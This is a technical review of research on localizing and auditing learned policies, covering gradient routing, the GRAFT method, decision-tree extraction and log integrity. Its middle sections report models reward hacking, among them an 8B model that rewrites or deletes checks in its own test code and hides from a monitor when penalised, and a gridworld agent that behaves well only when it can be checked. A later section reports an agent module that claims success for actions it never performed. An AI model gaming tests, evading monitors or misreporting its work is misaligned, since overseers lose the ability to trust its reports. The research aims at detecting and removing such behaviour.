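A designer who wants a particular division can impose one with gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. Training a neural network alternates between a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, meaning how each weight should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks some of the gradient, depending on the training example. In code, it replaces the output a of a group of neurons with

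m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The expression equals a for any m, so the network's output does not change. With m = 1 the neurons learn as usual, and with m = 0 they learn nothing from that example.

Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0.2 and 0.3 to an output that should be 1. An ordinary update might raise these contributions to 0.3 and 0.4. If the designer routes the example to the first part, only that part is updated, and the contributions become 0.3 and 0.3. Over many examples of the same kind, the first part comes to contribute most of the output.

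### Diamonds, ghosts and missing labels

The reinforcement learning experiment in the 2024 paper uses a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. Reaching either one ends the episode, and the agent should go only to the diamond. The trainer can't always tell which one the agent reached, because each is labeled only with probability p. The agent observes which squares have labels, so it can learn to behave well when the trainer can check but not otherwise.

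The policy has two expert networks, D for the diamond and G for the ghost, and a gate that outputs a number g between 0 and 1:

combined output = g × D + (1 − g) × G

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching either square. When the square has a label, gradient routing restricts the update to the matching expert and trains the gate to select that expert. When it has no label, the whole network learns as usual. After training, the researchers fix the gate g at 1, so only the diamond expert controls the agent.

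Unlabelled episodes can still strengthen the right expert. If the gate outputs 0.9 as the agent heads towards an unlabelled diamond, the diamond expert receives nine times as much of the gradient as the ghost expert. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of effect absorption. Once a part has begun to perform a function, it also absorbs most of the learning from related unlabelled examples.

They compared the method with two others. A naive agent lost 1 point for reaching a labelled ghost and earned 1 for reaching the diamond or any unlabelled square. It learned to avoid labelled ghosts and to visit unlabelled ones when they were closer than the diamond. A second agent, trained only on episodes whose outcome was known, never learned the task properly when p was below 40%. The routed agent did about as well with p at 5% as the other two did with p at 30%.

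The routed agent's advantage over the naive agent depends on when training stops, because the naive agent's true performance peaks before it learns to exploit the missing labels. When other researchers reproduced the experiment and used some of the labelled episodes to choose the stopping point, the naive agent did nearly as well as the routed one. The routed agent's diamond expert almost never headed for the ghost, but it walked into the ghost and ended the episode if the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond. An agent trained with access to every outcome eventually scored about 0.2 higher than the routed agent, although at p = 10% it needed three to four times as many training steps to reach the routed agent's level.

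### From a gridworld to language models

The first large successors did not use reinforcement learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed articles about biology to a small set of neurons and attention heads. Because the article labels were imperfect, deleting those neurons and heads removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the articles out of training, for the same general performance. Training needed about 6% more computation. In smaller models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as size increased.

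*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run produced a model that could be used in place of five models trained on different selections of data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar mask to models that already consist of many experts, and moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts that the developer can remove. Roland and colleagues reported that, as of July 2026, Anthropic had not used their method in production models.

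*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brought the idea back to reinforcement learning. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer of a pretrained model and trains only these. A monitor flags answers that hack the reward. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, and all others update both. The researchers also train the retain adapter on its own, usually on separate tasks that offer no hacks, and delete the forget adapter after training.

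The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the code that tested it. It earned the reward whenever its solution passed the test code it returned. The monitor recognised only tests rewritten to accept any solution and missed subtler changes, such as deleting the check that each number appears exactly once.

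Penalising flagged answers led the model to give up the obvious hack and remove that check in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. Under GRAFT, the monitor had no effect on the reward, so the model gained nothing by avoiding detection. It used the obvious hack in up to 38% of answers while the forget adapter was in place. After the adapter was deleted, the model hacked in only 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had then. When both adapters learned from every answer, deleting one still left hacks in about 22% of answers.

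This experiment doesn't show that GRAFT removes hacks the monitor misses. The model rarely tried them because the obvious hack already earned full reward. Some of the six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model provide better evidence. In one, the model earned extra reward for needless words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor didn't detect "indeed". The model learned to use both words, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both.

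GRAFT fails when a task's reward favours hacking too strongly. In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, so it never practised sorting. A reward penalty did slightly better there because it made honest answers worth trying. When only half of the arithmetic prompts allowed hacking, the simpler method of telling the model to hack during training and removing the instruction afterwards worked as well as GRAFT.

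### Finding a division or assigning one

The penalty on long connections needs no labels and can reveal an unexpected division, but the designer cannot choose how the network divides. Gradient routing lets the designer choose, but it requires labels for at least some of the experience. It also leaves each part as hard to read as an ordinary network, whereas Soligo and colleagues could trace the connections from inputs to actions in networks trained with the penalty.

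Named reward terms could supply the labels for routing. When the reward is a weighted sum, the policy-gradient update is also a sum, with one piece per term, so a designer could send each piece to a different part of the network. None of these studies tried this, and routing the updates separately would not stop the terms from interfering. The coffee robot can travel at only one speed at a time, so the parts trained on speed and on spills would learn to work together, and removing one would leave the other in situations it had never handled alone.

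Cloud and colleagues describe a similar problem by distinguishing capabilities from dispositions. A capability is a skill, such as finding a path, and a disposition determines what the agent uses its skills for. Wanted and unwanted behaviour often need the same skills, which makes capabilities hard to separate. Dispositions may be easier to separate, but the agent can behave unpredictably after one is removed, and further training to repair it could bring the disposition back.

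### Testing whether a function is only in one place

More than one part of a policy may be able to perform the same function. If one part is deleted, the rest of the policy may hold a second copy of its function, or enough of one to rebuild it quickly, just as a network can recompute a deleted observation channel from those that remain. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that finding the neurons associated with a task does not establish that they form a causally independent module.

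The simplest test of whether a part is separable is to delete it and measure what changes. Neuroscientists use a stricter test, the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only one function and damage to another region impairs only a second function. This guards against mistaking general damage for the loss of a specific function. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the neurons to which they had routed virology words in a language model, its error rose by 1.69 on virology but by 1.94 on ordinary text. The increase was larger on virology only after they retrained the model on some ordinary text and then on two virology examples, when error was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

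A more demanding test is to train a new network to recover the function from the parts that remain. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. The decoder reproduced the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about those digits.

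Retraining tests the whole model in the same way. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biology until it regained what it had lost, which took 92 million tokens. A model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects needed the same amount. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training, by a method called RMU, needed only 13 million, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. In reinforcement learning, an auditor would also have to compare how quickly policies relearn hacking, because any policy will probably relearn it eventually if the reward still favours it.

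It is less clear why routing works when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues studied this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They measured which weights each kind of text updated and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the designated part, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues did not find as strong a separation in their toy tasks and call their evidence for absorption weak.

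Researchers can also cut the connections between parts to see which ones the policy depends on. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that balance a pole on a cart, using networks with a controller, two intermediate modules and two action modules. When the direct connections from the controller to the action modules were cut and the path through the intermediate modules was left in place, the agents scored between 10 and 32, about the same as the 22.8 earned by acting at random. The intermediate modules were therefore not carrying the policy, although a diagram of the network suggests that the controller works through them.

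## Auditing trained policies through extracted rules

Most trained networks have no parts that an auditor can read or delete one at a time, but an auditor can extract readable rules from a network's behaviour without changing the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, the algorithm that later produced the SCoBots' decision trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of a tree much more easily than properties of a network.

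### A tree that imitates a network

VIPER works in rounds:

1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the action it chooses in each.
2. Train a decision tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, and label each state it visits with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, train another tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because a tree's mistakes take it to states that the network rarely visits, where the tree has no examples to follow.

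VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is the value of the network's action minus the value of the worst action. If these are 10 and 9.5 in one state and 10 and 0 in another, the second state counts 20 times as much. A perfect score in Atari Pong took a tree of 769 nodes with this weighting and 7,967 without it.

Bastani and colleagues then checked a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They wrote the tree and the rules of the game as linear inequalities and used a solver program to search for a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. The tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. After the researchers added one rule to the top of the tree, the solver proved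 that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

Such proofs need a model of the environment. The researchers did not have Atari Pong's rules in a suitable form, so they could prove only that small changes to a game state would not change the tree's action. For a cart that balances a pole, they used simplified physics and proved safety for the first ten time steps.

### What a proof about the tree leaves open

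The proof applies to the robot only if the tree controls it instead of the network, and only as far as the model of the environment is accurate. The network did not make the mistake that the tree made in simplified Pong, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network made others.

Even a very close imitation leaves a large gap. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that control small teams of simulated drones. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of decisions and had a collision probability of 0.3% per episode. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so the networks depart from the trees about four times in each. In the worst case, every departure causes a collision, which gives this bound for the networks:

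collision probability ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. The researchers therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence that the networks are safe under those conditions, but it comes from testing them directly, which does not require a tree.

The percentage of matching decisions also poorly predicts how well a tree performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree for the Atari game Road Runner matched its network on only 54.7% of decisions but scored higher. A simpler model for Ms. Pac-Man matched its network on 82.9% of decisions but performed badly. Some decisions matter far more than others, which is why VIPER weights them.

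Decision trees also struggle to control complex movement. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited trees to 1,024 leaves. Their tree for balancing a pole scored 488 to the neural network's 500, but their tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 to the network's 3,917.

Checking the network directly avoids the question of whether results about the extracted rules also hold for the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools for checking single decisions as mature. These tools can prove, for example, that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. Proofs about whole episodes still take a lot of computation because they must also cover the environment's responses.

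### Rules that several agents can share

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) uses extracted rules to compare independently trained agents. Liu trained eight small networks on each of two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height and loses 1 point per step, to a minimum of −500.

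Rules from different agents can be compared only if each label refers to the same states in every agent, so all eight agents shared one set of observation bins. To set the bins, Liu recorded episodes of random actions before training and divided the range of each observation channel into four bins with equal numbers of readings. CartPole has four channels, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible conditions, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096.

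A rule pairs a condition with an action. It enters an agent's rule set if, during training, the agent took that action at least eight times in that condition and on at least 70% of its visits to the condition. If an agent visited a condition 20 times and pushed right 16 times, the rule "push right" has a confidence of 0.8 and qualifies. If it pushed right only 12 times, the confidence is 0.6 and the condition gets no rule.

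### A log that exposes later edits

The rules are only as reliable as the log behind them, so Liu protected the log in two ways. The first uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hashₜ = H(hashₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Anyone who edits an old record has to recalculate every later hash. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log without updating the hashes, the checking program rejected the copy at that record.

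The second protection is replay. A program restarts the environment with the recorded random seed, repeats each recorded action and compares the resulting state, reward and ending with the log. All 2.9 million replayed steps matched exactly.

These checks show that the log is consistent with the environment, but not that it is complete or why the agent acted as it did. If someone left an episode out before calculating the hashes, the chain would still be valid and the other episodes would still replay. Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite it and recalculate the chain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends giving another party a copy of a recent hash and comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries for an agent that sends emails. *Hearsay* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents,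 using a separate process to record every request to the model and every reply.

### Six tests instead of one

Liu argues that "auditable" covers six different properties, and that an audit should report each of them separately:

| Test | What it measures | What a good result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Why the agent acted as it did |
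| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log can be restored exactly | That the compressed form explains the policy or saves space |
| Rule coverage | How often a new state has a matching rule | That the rule or the policy is right |
| Behavioural agreement | How often two agents choose the same action in new states | That they work in the same way |
| Composition quality | How well a policy merged from several rule sets performs | That it resolves conflicts in the best way |
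| Value-model reliability | Whether estimated Q-functions are accurate on new data | That combining them gives a good policy |

Liu's agents passed the first two tests, although the compressed logs were 8 to 10% larger than those from an ordinary compression program. They failed the last test. The estimated Q-functions hardly varied between states, and a policy that combined them using generalised policy improvement kept the pole up for only nine steps.

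*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found internal differences between policies that behaved identically, so even full agreement on the fourth test would not show how the networks work internally.

### Matching rules, different actions

Liu compared rule sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across both. If two agents have 100 rules each and share 72, there are 128 distinct rules and the similarity is 72/128 = 0.56. The average over all 28 pairs of CartPole agents was also 0.56, but in Acrobot the average was only 0.10.

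For one CartPole pair, Liu also measured how often the trained networks chose the same action. Their rule sets had a similarity of 0.58 and recommended the same action in all 77 conditions they shared. Yet on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's episodes, the networks agreed only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing the more common action in each half would have been right 51.3% of the time.

The counts for each half show how this happened:

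| Source of the states | Agent A pushed left | Agent B pushed left | Same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's episodes | 49% | 0% | 50.6% |
| Agent B's episodes | 99.9% | 52% | 52.2% |

Each agent pushed left about half the time in its own episodes but pushed in one direction almost every time in the other agent's episodes, so the two could agree on only about half of the states.

It is less clear why this did not show up in the rules. Liu suggests that the bins are too coarse, so two agents can share a rule for a condition and still act differently in most of the states it covers. The rules also summarise actions from all of training, including early exploration, whereas the comparison used the finished networks. Some of the fresh states may have had no shared rule.

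This pair shows that similar rules do not guarantee similar behaviour. It doesn't support Liu's stronger claim that rule overlap carries no information about agreement, because testing that claim would require comparing overlap and agreement across many pairs. The pair was also extreme, since Agent A kept the pole up for all 500 steps and Agent B scored 131, the lowest of the eight. Two good agents might agree more often.

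A second experiment showed that coverage and agreement can move in opposite directions within a single agent. Liu forced CartPole agents to follow their own rules during training wherever a rule applied. In all eight agents, the rules then covered more of the new states (76% on average, up from 48%) but matched the network's own choice less often (68%, down from 89%). An auditor who looked only at coverage would have thought the rules now described the network better. The procedure also kept bad rules in place. The agents could no longer try another action where a rule applied, so they collected no evidence against the rule, and no rule was ever withdrawn.

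### Merging the rules of eight agents

Liu also merged the eight rule sets into one policy. In each state, it looks up the matching rules and follows the one with the highest confidence. If no rule matches, it averages the outputs of the eight networks and takes the highest-scoring action. These are average scores over 100 episodes:

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the best training score | 164 | −500 |
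| Average of the eight agents | 331 | −500 |
| Best agent in this test | **500** | −500 |
| Averaged network outputs | **500** | −500 |
| Merged rules | 206 | −443 |
| Merged rules, rebuilt | 191 | **−142** |

The merged CartPole rules beat the agent with the highest training score by 42 points. Liu calls this result exploratory because that agent was chosen after training, and training scores proved to be a poor predictor of performance. Four of the eight agents scored 500, so the merged rules did much worse than a typical agent.

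In Acrobot, the agents' rules conflicted in 89% of decisions. Choosing among the conflicting rules at random scored −187, far better than choosing by confidence. Liu traced this to a mismatch between training and testing. Liu had built the rules from actions sampled during training, which included some unlikely ones, but in the test each network always took its most probable action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the most probable actions, using the same networks, bins and merging method, choosing by confidence scored −142 and choosing at random scored −234. An audit of extracted rules therefore has to state whether they came from sampled or most probable actions.

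Even the Acrobot score of −142 is modest, since an ordinary trained network in Ringer and Tokic's study scored −84. The result shows that merging can rescue poorly trained agents, but not that it improves good ones. On CartPole, averaging the networks is simpler than merging their rules and performs better. The advantage of merged rules is that the log records the rule behind each decision, the agent it came from, and whether other agents' rules conflicted with it.

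Liu limits these conclusions to two tasks, eight agents per task and one set of bins. The method would also be hard to apply to a larger robot. Thirty observation channels with four bins each would give 4³⁰ conditions (about 10¹⁸), and the robot would hardly ever visit the same one eight times. A designer would have to choose a few channels first, and the rules could then miss how the network uses the others.

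### Twenty-five named modules

Rules extracted from behaviour can misdescribe the whole policy. An audit of source code can reveal a simpler problem, a named part that has no effect. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source agent that is ordinary software built around a language model, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its documentation lists 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, including causal reasoning, theory of mind and a "global workspace" that is supposed to share information between the other modules.

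For each module, the audit asked four questions:

1. What does the code compute?
2. Is this a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a simple heuristic with a grand name, or an empty shell?
3. Does the result reach an output, by changing either what the program does next or the content it returns?
4. Does the module affect anything else?

Language-model agents with read-only access answered the questions and cited line numbers, so that a person could check each answer.

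None of the 25 modules influenced which steps the program took. The values computed by 18 of them never reached any output. Values from four more reached the output only as decoration, such as a text prefix, or as data that nothing used. The other three had partial results. One discarded most of what it computed, one called the language model but did not use seven of its intermediate results, and one reported success for actions it had not performed.

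Several of these modules would appear to work if one checked only which code ran. The global workspace produced a "consciousness score", but its code never read the module contents, so the score was 0.3867 for all 200 sets of contents that the researchers tried. Another module's broadcast function ran without sending anything. The memory module did affect the rest of the program, but only by accident, because it reset the random number generator that other modules shared.

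Chen and colleagues predicted how 11 of the modules would respond to changes in their inputs or internal values, then made those changes. None of the results contradicted the reading of the code. They also repaired two modules that contained a real algorithm with faulty connections. After the repairs, a planner solved all 36 test tasks instead of one, and a controller's error fell by 52%. The repairs show that the researchers could use the audit to distinguish a broken algorithm from a missing one, although they designed the tasks themselves.

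The count of 18 comes from one program and is weak evidence of how common the problem is. For 14 of the modules, the only evidence is the language models' reading of the code, and the researchers did not measure how reliable that reading was. They also examined one module of a second system, in which the calculation and the check for false positives were both sound. Because of a missing dictionary entry, the program never ran the check, and it classed random noise as an integrated system.

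A designer can test a reward term in the same way, by changing the value it returns and checking whether the total reward changes. Whatever its name, the term is connected if the total changes and disconnected if it doesn't. The test does not show how a connected term affects the policy.
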